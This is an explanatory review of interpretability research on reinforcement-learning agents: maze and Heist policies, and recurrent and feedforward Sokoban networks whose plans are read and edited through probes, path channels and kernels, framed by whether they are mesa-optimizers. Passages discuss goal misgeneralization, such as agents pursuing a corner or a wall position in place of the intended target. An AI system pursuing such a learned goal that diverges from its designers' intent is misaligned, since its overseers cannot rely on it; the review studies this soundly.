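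A further analysis of network 5 found channels in the last convolutional layer that signal directions. The researcher started with two mazes that differed in the position of a single wall, so that the route to the cheese began upward in one and to the right in the other. The researcher then rotated both mazes to get eight versions and looked for channels in that layer whose activations differed most. The activations of channel 121 summed to over 35 in the two versions where the route led up and to about 10 or less in the other six. Channel 73 did the same for routes to the right, and other channels seemed to signal left, down or a mixture. The high values appeared only around the mouse's position.

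In 1,000 large mazes where the mouse was at the decision square, the cheese was in the training region and channel 73 had a high value, the cheese lay to the right 98 per cent of the time, and the mouse went right. When the cheese was outside the region, the mouse still went right 98 per cent of the time, but the cheese lay in that direction only 33 per cent of the time. In another 65 per cent of cases, going right led to the corner. The channel's value therefore indicates the policy's next move, whether that move leads to the cheese or to the corner.

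The channels also influence the choice. The researcher put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of 15×15 cells, where a push upward usually leads the mouse astray, and set channel 121 to zero. This raised the share of mazes in which the mouse reached the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent. Setting 16 such channels to zero in one maze changed many of the action probabilities, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, so the information is spread over many channels.

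The researcher's hypothesis is that many components each push the policy toward a particular move, some because it leads to the cheese and others because it leads to the corner, and that the last layers add up these pushes. This could happen with either a search or a spatial heuristic, since both end by comparing scores for the available moves. Telling them apart requires knowing how each push arises. The original pair of mazes shows that moving one wall can reverse a push, but a wall next to the mouse would do so under almost any rule. Recording the direction channels while moving a distant opening, as in the proposed test by route length, would show how far ahead they respond.

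### An agent with several targets

A more recent study trained a policy on Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys, opens the matching locks and then reaches a gem. The keys always come in the order blue, green, red. The network was similar to the maze policy but smaller, with five convolutional layers instead of 15. After training, its average reward was 9.99 out of 10. A network this shallow can hardly trace long routes cell by cell, so the high score is not evidence of search.

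When the researchers swapped the object in the T-shaped maze to look for separate channels for each object, like the cheese channels, they found that the same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. Adding a constant to every activation in the last convolutional layer changed the agent's target. In a maze without locks, the unedited agent went for the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials. Adding 4.8 made it go for the green key first in 94 per cent, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key first in 52 per cent.

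The researchers propose that strongly negative activations mark the regions that the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end, as the agent collected the objects. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent always went into the remaining arm, though all four were still open. Setting 13 of the layer's 32 channels to zero was enough to keep the agent out of an arm, whatever object the arm contained.

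The network's map of places still to visit contains candidate destinations, but the network does not seem to compare them by what they lead to. In the maze without locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, which ends the game with the full reward. An agent that compared plans by their outcomes would have done so, but this one nearly always collected the blue key first. Locks made that order necessary in the training mazes, so the result is stronger evidence of a learned habit than of an absence of search in ordinary levels.

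The researchers also trained linear probes on each layer to read the current target object and the direction the agent should move. The probes read the target with 99.3 per cent accuracy in the third convolutional layer. Accuracy for the direction reached only 67.3 per cent, in a later fully connected layer, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing. The network therefore selects a target well before a linear probe can reliably read the direction. The probes looked only for the next move, and a network that planned a route would need to represent moves farther ahead.

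### Applying the four checks

The maze policy passes the check for representing a target, because its cheese channels encode where the cheese is and editing them changes where the mouse goes.

No one has shown that the network represents candidate plans. The strongest hints are the spreading patterns around the mouse and the separate pushes for different moves, but the patterns don't extend beyond the mouse's surroundings and the pushes concern only its next move. The attractions to the cheese and the corner could count as candidate goals, but they would be candidate plans only if the network also represented a route to each.

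The evidence about evaluation is mixed. The policy is less likely to go for cheese at the end of a longer route, as it would be if it scored routes by their length. A pull toward the cheese that weakened as it spread through the corridors would have the same effect without comparing routes. The critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, would be a natural source of scores for a search. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic of their CoinRun agent gave the highest value to positions next to the wall at the end of the level. When they made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it got there. If the agent chose its moves by searching for positions that the critic rates highly, it would have stayed at the wall. The maze policy might differ from the CoinRun agent, but the same training method produced both.

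Editing the direction channels changes the mouse's behaviour, but these channels represent only a single move, which is not a plan. No one has found a representation of a longer sequence of moves, so the causal effect of a plan cannot yet be tested.

Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their agents search. They define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, asking whether a policy's path is better explained by a mixture of reward-seeking agents or by a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, they tested a policy that keeps going to the goal's old location and calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it is an agent. Because the test considers only behaviour, it would give the same result for a search algorithm and a spatial heuristic that produced the same path. They state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without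 it.

### Belief or motive

Mini and colleagues describe their edits as working through the network's "internal motivational API", meaning a set of controls for its goals. One reader objected that channel 55 might instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, which should change in any agent when the cheese moves, whatever the agent's goals. If so, editing the channel could send the agent to a different place without changing its goals.

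One of the researchers replied that changing the agent's belief about where the cheese is counts as part of changing its cheese-seeking motivation. He argued that a motivation is made of ordinary computations that draw the agent to a target, so any single step will look like mere bookkeeping. The reader agreed that motivations must be made of simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs could control a more capable agent. The reader thought such an agent would make complicated plans, and no one could reliably predict how editing a belief would change its behaviour.

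The cheese vector results favour the reader's interpretation of these channels. Subtracting the vector makes the policy act as if the cheese were hidden, while adding it has no effect, as one would expect if the channels carry information about the world. The first check is only whether the network represents and uses the goal object's position, so its result stands, but it is weaker evidence of search. A search program needs both the target's position and a criterion that counts reaching it as success. In the maze policy, that criterion may exist only in the weights that turn the cheese's position into a tendency to move towards it, whereas Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly.

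### What a search for route plans would look for

Evidence for candidate plans is missing partly because researchers have looked for other things. Mini and colleagues searched for representations of the goal, and the direction study searched for the next move. No published study seems to have probed this network for planned routes, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent, so an advocate of internal search can fairly argue that the missing evidence does not rule out such plans.

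A good place to start would be with the mouse on the decision square or a few steps before it. A probe could be trained to predict whether each nearby open cell lies on the route to the cheese or on the route to the corner. If the network represented only the branch that the mouse was about to take, the probe might just be reading the coming moves. A representation of the other branch as well would be the first sign of a candidate that the mouse rejects. The experimenter could then block the rejected branch with a distant wall to see whether its representation fades, and finally edit the representation to see whether the mouse takes a different branch.

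As in the Sokoban study, the probes should be linear and do much better on the trained network than on the raw observation. They should also take input from only a few neighbouring positions and outperform probes trained on a network with random weights. The 32×32 grid at the end of the first block is best for this, because its positions are narrower than a maze cell.

Because the network can carry information only a limited distance, such probes will most likely find routes of a few cells around the mouse, perhaps with short dead ends removed. Finding a complete route across a 25×25 maze would be surprising and would suggest that the network had learned to merge distant parts of the maze.

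## Why does a recurrent Sokoban agent play better when given time to think?

Researchers have found representations of the cheese's position and a signal favoring the next move inside the maze policy, but no route. They have found whole routes represented inside a recurrent agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and these routes grow and change even while the agent stands still. The agent also solves more levels if it has to wait a few timesteps before its first move, as one would expect if it uses the time to search.

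In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push, for example into a corner, can make a level impossible to finish. Each level in this research is a 10×10 grid whose outer squares are walls, leaving 8×8 squares for the agent, four boxes and four targets. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for each box it takes off a target and a little for every step.

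Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the agent and released the levels in three sets. The unfiltered set comes straight from a level generator. To make the medium set, they trained a small network with one recurrent layer and erased its memory at every timestep. It solved about 95 per cent of the easy levels, so they generated new levels and kept those that it failed in ten attempts. The hard set contains 3,332 levels that a larger recurrent network also failed in ten attempts. Because the medium levels were selected because a very shallow policy without memory failed them, they are useful for detecting the benefits of extra computation, but a gain there would overstate the gain on an average level.

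### The DRC architecture

The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM layer has a memory and uses learned gates to control what the memory keeps, what it adds and what it passes on. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a grid, and the layer computes its gates with convolutions. At each position, it updates the memory c and the output h as follows:

c_new = f · c_old + i · j
h = o · tanh(c_new)

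Here j is the new content, f controls how much of the old memory the layer keeps, i controls how much new content it adds, and o controls how much of the result it passes on. The grid has one position for each square of the board and 32 channels at each position.

DRC(D,N) stacks D such layers and runs the stack N times per timestep. Each run is an internal tick. At every tick, each layer receives the encoded picture of the board, and the bottom layer also receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. After the last tick, a dense layer of 256 units turns the result into action probabilities and a prediction of future reward.

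The standard version, DRC(3,3), runs nine layers in sequence per timestep, after two convolutions that encode the picture. Each layer uses 3×3 patches, so nine layers can move information nine squares. The playable area is only eight squares wide, so every square can influence every other within one timestep. A box's route can still be much longer than nine squares if it winds around walls. Unlike the maze policy's grid, this one never shrinks, so neighbouring corridors and walls keep separate positions.

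A thinking step repeats all 9 layer runs on the same observation, so six thinking steps raise the total before the first move from 9 to 63.

The DRC also has a faster way to spread information, which Guez and colleagues call pool-and-inject. At each tick, the network takes the mean and the maximum of every channel over the whole board, combines them with learned weights, and gives the result to every square at the next tick. A distant event can therefore affect every square within one tick. The summary does not preserve the event's location, so it could convey that some box is stuck but could not trace a corridor. When Guez and colleagues removed this step, the network learned more slowly at first but eventually reached the same performance.

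### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues wanted to test for planning without examining a network's internal workings. They proposed that a planning agent should generalize across many situations, learn from little data, and make good use of extra thinking time. To test the last of these, they made trained agents do nothing for up to ten timesteps at the start of each episode. Five DRC networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, solved about 5 per cent more with the extra time. A network with ordinary LSTM layers, whose memory is not arranged as a grid, did not improve, so recurrent memory alone does not produce the gain.

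Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion timesteps. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 per cent, and the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The improvement was larger on harder levels, and levels that the network solved only with more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions.

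That pattern counts against the less interesting explanation that a few idle steps help only by filling the network's memory, which holds nothing about a level when the episode begins. Filling the memory would help on short and long levels alike, whereas building a route piece by piece would take more time for a longer route.

The number of thinking steps the DRC needed to solve a level did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to explore. A level can be hard for A* because many sequences of pushes look promising, even if the right one is short. The thinking time the DRC needs seems to depend on something else, so the DRC probably does not work through board positions one after another as A* does.

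The benefit of thinking steps appeared early in training, within the first 70 million timesteps, and grew slightly until about 200 million. After that, it stayed constant on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learned better rules for when to spend time on medium levels. Alternatively, the trained network may have solved more of those levels without waiting, leaving fewer that thinking steps could help it solve.

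### Stacking layers or repeating them

Guez and colleagues also tested whether nine layer runs per timestep are equally useful in different arrangements. They compared DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once each, with DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times with the same weights.

| Agent | Different layers | Ticks | Layer runs per timestep | Layer runs before the first move, with six thinking steps |
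|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| DRC(3,3) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 63 |
| DRC(1,9) | 1 | 9 | 9 | 63 |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 1 | 9 | 63 |

On the unfiltered levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended up about as good, and DRC(1,9) did worse. After a billion timesteps of training on medium levels, DRC(9,1) solved 94 per cent of the medium test levels, against 91.5 per cent for DRC(3,3). It also solved 80 per cent of the hard set. All three agents have the same number of layer runs, so their differences must come from something else, such as the number of weights. DRC(1,9), for example, has no more weights than DRC(1,1).

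These results differ from those of Schwarzschild and colleagues, whose maze solvers did better when they reused the same weights at every depth. But all DRC agents reuse their weights from one timestep to the next, so even DRC(9,1) has to learn a computation it can repeat, unlike the maze solvers without shared weights.

An agent can also plan without internal ticks. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning both in DRC agents that run their layers once per timestep and in agents with more ticks than usual. Taufeeque and colleagues found that DRC(1,1) also improves with thinking steps. It runs a single layer once per timestep, so it has to build any long route over many timesteps. Its plans predict the next few box moves well but predict distant ones less well than DRC(3,3)'s plans do, and the levels it solves with more thinking steps are not longer than the others.

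### Greedy by default

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the levels that DRC(3,3) solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. On these levels, the agent without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four steps too early. With thinking steps, the first three boxes took much longer to reach their targets, while the time for the fourth hardly changed.

In one level, the agent without thinking steps moved one box a square to the right. It then pushed a second box towards its target, which blocked a third box from reaching its own. After six thinking steps, the agent dealt with the second box first, which left room for the other two. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a summary of the research for a wider audience, concludes from levels like this one that the network is greedy by default, putting boxes on targets as soon as possible for the immediate reward, and that thinking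 time corrects this.

Extra time does not always improve play. In another medium level, the agent solved the puzzle with or without extra time but took a longer route after thinking. On one larger level from a collection made for human players, the network succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more. A search algorithm that keeps its best solution so far never gets worse with more time. The DRC keeps no such record, so its plan can change from a good one to a bad one.

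### Pacing

The trained agent sometimes walks in a cycle of its own accord, returning to the same square without touching a box, as if "buying time", in the words of *Pacing Outside the Box*. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on the medium validation levels, and most began in the first five steps of an episode.

Several experiments tested whether pacing serves to give the network more computation. Forcing six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. In another test, the agent was made to stand still whenever it was about to start a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed the same path as in the original run for 30 steps or more. For DRC(1,1), thinking steps removed just over 60 per cent of cycles.

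The agent tends to pace in cycles when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it does. On hard levels, a probe that reads the plan scored 51 per cent at the start of cycles, against 68 per cent at comparable moments outside them. Its score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside.

In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with an added do-nothing action. The penalty was 0.1 for a move and between 0.05 and 0.1 for standing still, depending on the run. When the penalty for standing still was smaller, the agent stood still more and walked in cycles less, but the total number of steps it spent waiting stayed about the same. The solve rates ranged from 70 down to 60 per cent, which they regard as similar.

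Pacing reduces the agent's return by more than the step penalty, because training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step. Finishing a level earns 10 points, which are worth about 4.0 at the start if the agent takes 30 steps, the median solution length on the unfiltered levels. A four-step cycle reduces that to 3.55. If we count only this reward, the cycle must raise the chance of finishing by about an eighth to be worthwhile, for example from 70 to 79 per cent. Six thinking steps raise success by much less than that on average, so training should favour pacing only on levels where the gain is unusually large.

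Taufeeque and colleagues call the cycles deliberate. Their evidence shows that pacing works as extra computing time and that training encourages it, but it does not require the network to represent that pacing gives it more time. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31 per cent, against 13 per cent for always answering yes. A simpler mechanism could produce the same behaviour. If no plan is strong enough to commit the agent to a push, weak tendencies might move it back and forth until one becomes stronger.

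### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself in a DRC(3,3) agent that they had trained for 250 million timesteps. They reasoned that a plan on a grid could take the form of a note at each square, and they trained linear probes to read two such notes:

- The agent's approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square.
- The box's push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

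Either note can also be "never". Together, the notes for all the squares describe a path for the agent and a path for each box. The true values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode had ended.

Each of the smallest probes reads the 32 memory channels at a single square and has 160 parameters. These probes did far better than baseline probes that saw only the board. Probes that also read the eight surrounding squares were barely better, so the network stores the note for a square at that square's position in the grid. When drawn as arrows, the notes usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

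During the computation, some paths grew forward from boxes and others backward from targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, the first path followed an obvious route that did not work, and the network replaced it with a longer route that did. To measure the improvement, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five timesteps in 1,000 episodes and read the plan after each of the 15 additional ticks. Both probes' scores rose over these ticks, so the plan increasingly matched what the agent later did.

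The score could also rise only because the network gradually works out its next few actions. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which rules this out for DRC(3,3). The median solution on the unfiltered levels takes fewer than 50 steps.

### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's memory. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory on the squares of the short route, and the vector for the direction leading into the long route at its start. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels with a choice of route for the agent and 200 with a choice for a box. For comparison, they made edits of the same size with randomly initialized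 probes.

| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, random probe | Box takes long route | Same, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between probes, with standard deviations of over 30 points for the agent's routes. Any strong disturbance on the short route might sometimes make the agent avoid it. The comparison is therefore weakest for boxes in the first layer and strongest in the third.

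Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on hard levels instead of specially built ones, with a more precise way of changing the activations. Changing the planned direction of a box altered the agent's behaviour as intended in 49 per cent of cases on average, or 82.5 per cent if they counted any of the three alternative directions that did not obviously ruin the level. Edits to the agent's own planned path worked in 7 per cent of cases on average and 21 per cent at best. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and switched to it, so it was still correcting its plan during play.

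### Path channels

Later work showed that the plan could be read without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the DRC(3,3) network, 32 in each of three layers, and found that single channels hold parts of the plan. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They classify 59 channels as path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent, and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight show where things are (mostly the targets), eight hold the next action, and 21 have no clear interpretation.

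To check that the path channels carry the plan from one timestep to the next, the researchers erased these channels' memory at each timestep, so the network had to recompute their values from the latest observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. The plan the network can compute from scratch in nine layer runs is evidently much worse than the one it builds up over several timesteps. However, these are medium levels, which Guez and colleagues selected because a small network without memory failed them.

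Some path channels represent moves within about the next ten steps, while others represent later moves. Suppose two boxes have to pass through the same square, the first going up and the second going right. The long-term channel for "right" is active at that square well in advance, and its value passes to the short-term channel only after the first box has gone. The plan therefore includes the order of the moves as well as the boxes' paths.

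The network uses its next-move channels to turn the plan into an action. Four of them extract the next move at the agent's square, and four more use the pooling step to copy it to the whole board, where the dense layer reads it. Editing the pooled channels changed the action as intended in 99.7 per cent of cases, and editing the box channels did so in 86.3 per cent.

The paths grow through the weights between the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights plan-extension kernels. If a push to the right moves a box one square over, a kernel activates "right" at the square where the box lands. The same kind of kernel also extends paths backward, from a target to the square from which a box would arrive. Turn kernels activate a push in a different direction, but they are weaker, so a path goes straight unless something stops it. Walls, targets and boxes add negative values that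 keep paths from running through them.

Negative values also travel along a path. If a path ends at a wall, the kernels carry the negative value back towards the start and cancel the last few pushes, which lets another path take over. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, shows an example in which erasing the negative values made the agent ignore the wall.

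The short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at each square. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes were active at first with similar values, but the slightly stronger one took over within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

These findings come from detailed work on one network, but Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels and extension kernels in four others they trained separately.

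### One plan extension by hand

A small example shows how these parts could work together. A box stands on square 1, the target is square 7, and # marks a wall:

```
1  2  3  #
4  #  #  #
5  6  7  #
```

The agent pushes the box from squares that the map leaves out. The correct route is down, down, right, right. The top row is a dead end. If the agent pushes the box to square 2, it can't get past the box to push it back, and the level is lost.

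The encoder starts by activating "right" and "down" at square 1, because the box can go either way. It also activates "right" at square 6, because that push would put a box on the target. In each round, every active push activates the next or previous push along its path. In this simplified example, the wall has no effect until the path along the top reaches it.

| Round | Top row | Route to the target |
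|---|---|---|
| Start | "Right" active at 1 | "Down" active at 1, "right" active at 6 |
| 1 | "Right" spreads to 2 | "Down" spreads to 4, "right" spreads back to 5 |
| 2 | "Right" at 3 meets the wall and turns negative | "Right" at 5 strengthens "down" at 4 through a turn kernel |
| 3 | The negative value cancels "right" at 2 | "Down" at 4 strengthens "down" at 1 |
| 4 | It cancels "right" at 1 | "Down" at 1 has no rival left |

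The four pushes of the correct route are all active after one round, because the path grows from both ends. But after one or two rounds, "right" and "down" are both active at square 1, so if the agent had to choose then, it might push the box into the dead end. Extra time helps here because it lets the network eliminate the route that fails.

The two columns of the table resemble the two slow methods for solving mazes. The correct route grows like a wave from both ends, so it takes about half as many rounds as a wave from one end. The top row shrinks like a dead end in dead-end filling, and its length determines how many rounds that takes. Neither process uses the shortcuts that merge distant parts of a maze, so longer paths take more rounds.

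Each timestep has nine layer runs, so the four rounds could fit into one timestep. They would take two if each layer extended paths only through its own memory, once per tick. The real network is slower than both estimates. On hard levels, the number of squares with a planned push grew by only 2.0 per timestep during cycles and 1.4 outside them. A square's activation probably has to build up over several layer runs before it is strong enough to pass on, and some new pushes replace old ones without making the plan longer.

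Extra thinking time also doesn't help when a path is too long for the signal to survive. The dense layer accepts only 10×10 boards, so in the 2024 paper Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes and tested the network on larger boards with long zigzag corridors. It solved boards up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. In the later paper, multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 allowed the network to solve a 40×40 level, because the original kernels had been too weak to sustain the longer paths.

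### Applying the four checks

The evidence supports counting the DRC as having a represented target, because the kernels that start paths at targets are part of the mechanism that chooses the action. Eight channels encode mostly target positions, and the backward half of each plan starts at a target. The direct test is to edit the represented target and see whether the agent goes elsewhere, and its results are stronger for the maze policy than for this one. A probe for which target the agent will fill next scored only 54 per cent, and editing what it read changed the agent's action as intended in fewer than 5 per cent of cases on average. The DRC receives the targets as input again each time a layer runs, so it has little need to store its own copy.

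The network represents candidate plans. It activates pushes along routes that the agent does not take, and two routes for one box can be active at the same time. This evidence is missing for the maze policy.

The network evaluates routes by where they lead. A route loses activation if it runs into a wall and gains activation if it connects to a target. A rule based on straight-line direction cannot make this distinction. The evaluation is incomplete, however, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. Each box's route leads to a target, but the computation does not seem to account for the fact that the target can hold only one box.

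Editing the notes, the path channels or the next-action channels changes what the agent does. This causal check has the strongest support, since edits to box plans succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time both in the third layer of Bush and colleagues' agent and in the path channels.

### Search or settling?

The researchers who know this network best have given different answers to whether it searches. Their 2024 paper defines search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The paper concludes, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not do this, because the researchers had found neither several plans active at once nor a value for each plan. A probe could read the network's overall prediction of reward almost perfectly, but this prediction may only reflect how many squares the agent still has to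 walk over.

A version of the later paper reaches the opposite conclusion and presents the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer. By then the researchers had found competing routes in the network and how it selects one of them. They argue that a path's activation serves as both the plan and its value, which would explain why they had found no separate representation of value. In their slides, they describe this a little more cautiously as "sort of a value function".

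A sceptic could say that the network merely settles into a stable state, as many systems without plans do, such as a stretched net when released. Each square of the DRC's grid adjusts to its neighbours, and the plan is whatever pattern remains when the adjustments stop. The network never lists complete solutions and compares them. It also keeps no record of its best plan so far, so extra time can sometimes make it play worse.

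The description is accurate, but it does not rule out search. Spreading a wave through a maze is a standard search method, and it also consists of local adjustments. Like dead-end filling, cancelling "right" in the example above counts as search because the network drops the route based on where it leads. The definition in the 2024 paper also allows partial plans.

The sceptic's description fits better where the choice depends on something other than outcomes. When two routes are equally good, a small initial advantage decides between them, which does no harm. When routes differ in length, the values along a path do not record how long it is. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the route that connects to the target first wins, which usually favours the shorter one. A wave finds shortest routes in the same way, but it gives every step equal weight, whereas the DRC's kernels extend straight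 paths more strongly than turns. The network could therefore prefer a longer route with few turns to a shorter one with many. A level offering that choice would show how far its ranking departs from a ranking by number of steps.

Bush and colleagues also give examples in which the agent adapts its plan when walls appear or disappear during play, even though its training levels had no such changes. A stored set of responses to familiar boards would be unlikely to do this, while a process that extends and cancels paths on the current board would do it without further learning.

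### Is there a separate objective?

The DRC more clearly represents candidate plans than the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues require. The network represents targets and boxes, but the goal of putting boxes on targets seems to exist only in the weights that start backward paths at targets and those that stop a path when it arrives. Researchers have found no activation pattern that represents this goal and that they could replace with another goal while leaving the rest of the search intact.

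The mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe does not use the critic, the output that predicts future reward, to choose between routes. The values it does use also differ from the training reward, which penalizes every step, whereas the path activations do not capture the length of a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this a learned objective that differs harmlessly from the training objective. On a stricter reading, the network has a search procedure with its objective built in, much as a maze-solving program might have the exit's colour written into its code.

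The path channels make it possible to test directly whether the agent's objective is separable from the rest of the network. An experimenter could change the few encoder weights that start backward paths at targets so that they respond to another feature of the board, such as a mark on the floor, and leave the extension and pruning weights unchanged. If the agent then pushed boxes to the marks by good routes, the objective would be separable, even though it is in the weights. If its plans failed, the knowledge of what to aim for would be spread through the weights that build the plans.

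## Can a feedforward ResNet plan in Sokoban?

The DRC builds its plans over several timesteps and keeps them in memory. A feedforward network starts again from the board at every timestep, so it has to finish any planning within one pass. Three research groups have trained feedforward ResNets on the same Sokoban levels as the DRC, and two of them have looked for plans inside the networks. ResNets are convolutional networks built from residual blocks like those in the maze policy.

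### Why waiting cannot help a network without memory

Thinking steps, which improved the DRC's play, can't tell us anything about a ResNet. A feedforward policy computes its action probabilities as

π = f(x),

where x is the current board. If the agent stands still for six timesteps, the board is still x, so the probabilities are still f(x). Every later move also depends only on the board at that moment. The agent's chance of solving the level therefore stays the same, apart from any loss if the wait counts towards the time limit.

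The gain from waiting is zero by construction for a feedforward network, even one that searches. For example, the value iteration network of Tamar and colleagues has a planning algorithm built into each pass, and it would gain nothing from waiting. A zero gain shows that the network did no extra computation, but not whether it plans within a pass.

Pacing in a cycle does not help a ResNet either, because the network outputs the same action probabilities each time the agent returns to the same board. An agent that always took the most probable action would repeat the cycle until time ran out.

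Guez and colleagues treated the use of extra thinking time as one of three signs of planning, so a ResNet fails that part of their test whatever it computes. They still thought a deep feedforward network should in principle be able to plan by running an iterative procedure within one timestep, though it cannot save partial results for the next. Testing this means comparing networks of different depths or following the activations from layer to layer.

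### How well the ResNets play

Guez and colleagues' ResNet has 27 convolutional layers in nine sections of three. The first two sections shrink the picture to a 10×10 grid, with one position per square of the board, and the other seven keep that size. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained a ResNet of nearly the same design in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an earlier version of the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues. Their network never shrinks the board because its input already has one pixel per square.

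The figure of 52.6 million parameters that Guez and colleagues give for their ResNet is probably a typographical error. The layers described in the paper add up to about 3.2 million, and the same way of counting gives exactly the printed figure for another network in the paper, a plain convolutional one. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues asked Guez's team about the paper's parameter counts and learned that some contain typographical errors.

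The table shows the share of levels solved by networks that trained on unfiltered levels, without thinking steps.

| Network | Parameters | Training timesteps | Unfiltered | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (Guez and colleagues) | About 3.2 million | 1 billion | 96% | – | – |
| DRC(3,3) (Guez and colleagues) | 2.0 million as printed | 1 billion | 99% | – | – |
| ResNet (Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) | 3.07 million | 1 billion | 95.4% | 50.0% | – |
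| DRC(3,3) (Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) | 1.29 million | 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | – |
| ResNet (Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) | 3.07 million | 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% | 26.2% |
| DRC(3,3) (Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) | 1.29 million | 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 42.8% |

Scores on unfiltered levels are weak evidence about planning, because the plain convolutional network solved 92 per cent of them with only nine layers. The one-layer network without memory that Guez and colleagues used to select the medium levels did slightly better.

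The medium levels are more informative because they are the ones this one-layer network failed. A 27-layer ResNet, also without memory, solved 59.4 per cent of them. The extra depth is the obvious explanation, but the ResNet also has about three times as many parameters as a one-layer DRC. A second copy of the one-layer network, trained from a different random start, might also solve some of the levels the first copy happened to fail.

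The ResNet learns much more slowly than the DRC. After 20 million timesteps, Guez and colleagues' ResNet solved 14 per cent of unfiltered levels, while their DRC(3,3) solved 80 per cent. In Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' experiment, the gap on medium levels shrank from 29 percentage points after 100 million timesteps to 17 after two billion, and the ResNet was still improving. So at least part of the ResNet's shortfall comes from training, not from a limit on what it can represent.

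One likely reason the ResNet learns slowly is that it does not reuse its weights. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the DRC extends its plans with the same few kernels every time its layers run. A ResNet that extended plans step by step would have to learn such kernels separately in each layer. Nobody has looked for them in a ResNet, but if they exist, the kernels in neighbouring layers should resemble each other.

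To compare the two kinds of network at equal strength, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also plotted each network's score on medium and hard levels against its score on unfiltered levels at many points in training. The ResNet and the DRC(3,3) fell on the same curve, with the DRC further along it. If only the DRC planned, we would expect it to do better on hard levels than a ResNet that matched it on unfiltered ones. However, the comparison may be unfair to the DRC, because the hard levels are ones that another DRC(3,3) had failed.

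### Reading plans layer by layer

Bush and colleagues applied their three-step method to a ResNet in an appendix to their study of the DRC. The network has 24 residual blocks, which they call layers. Each block passes its input through a convolution, a normalization step, a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), another convolution and another normalization step. It then adds the original input and applies a final ReLU. Every block has 32 channels and keeps the grid at 8×8, so each position stands for the same square of the board in every layer. A dense layer of 256 units then feeds the policy and the critic.

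Bush and colleagues trained this network for 250 million timesteps but do not report how many levels it solves. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' ResNet solved 18.6 per cent of medium levels after 100 million timesteps and 39.7 per cent after 500 million, so the network Bush and colleagues examined may have been far from fully trained.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer to read the same information as in the DRC, about box pushes and the agent's approach. As in the DRC, the network seems to store the information for a square at that square's position. The box probes improve until about layer 10 and the agent probes until about layer 16, and each then gets worse. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first works out how the boxes should move and then what this means for the agent's path. A DRC(9,1) that they trained shows a similar order, with probes reading box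 moves reliably at layers 6 to 8 and agent moves at layers 8 and 9.

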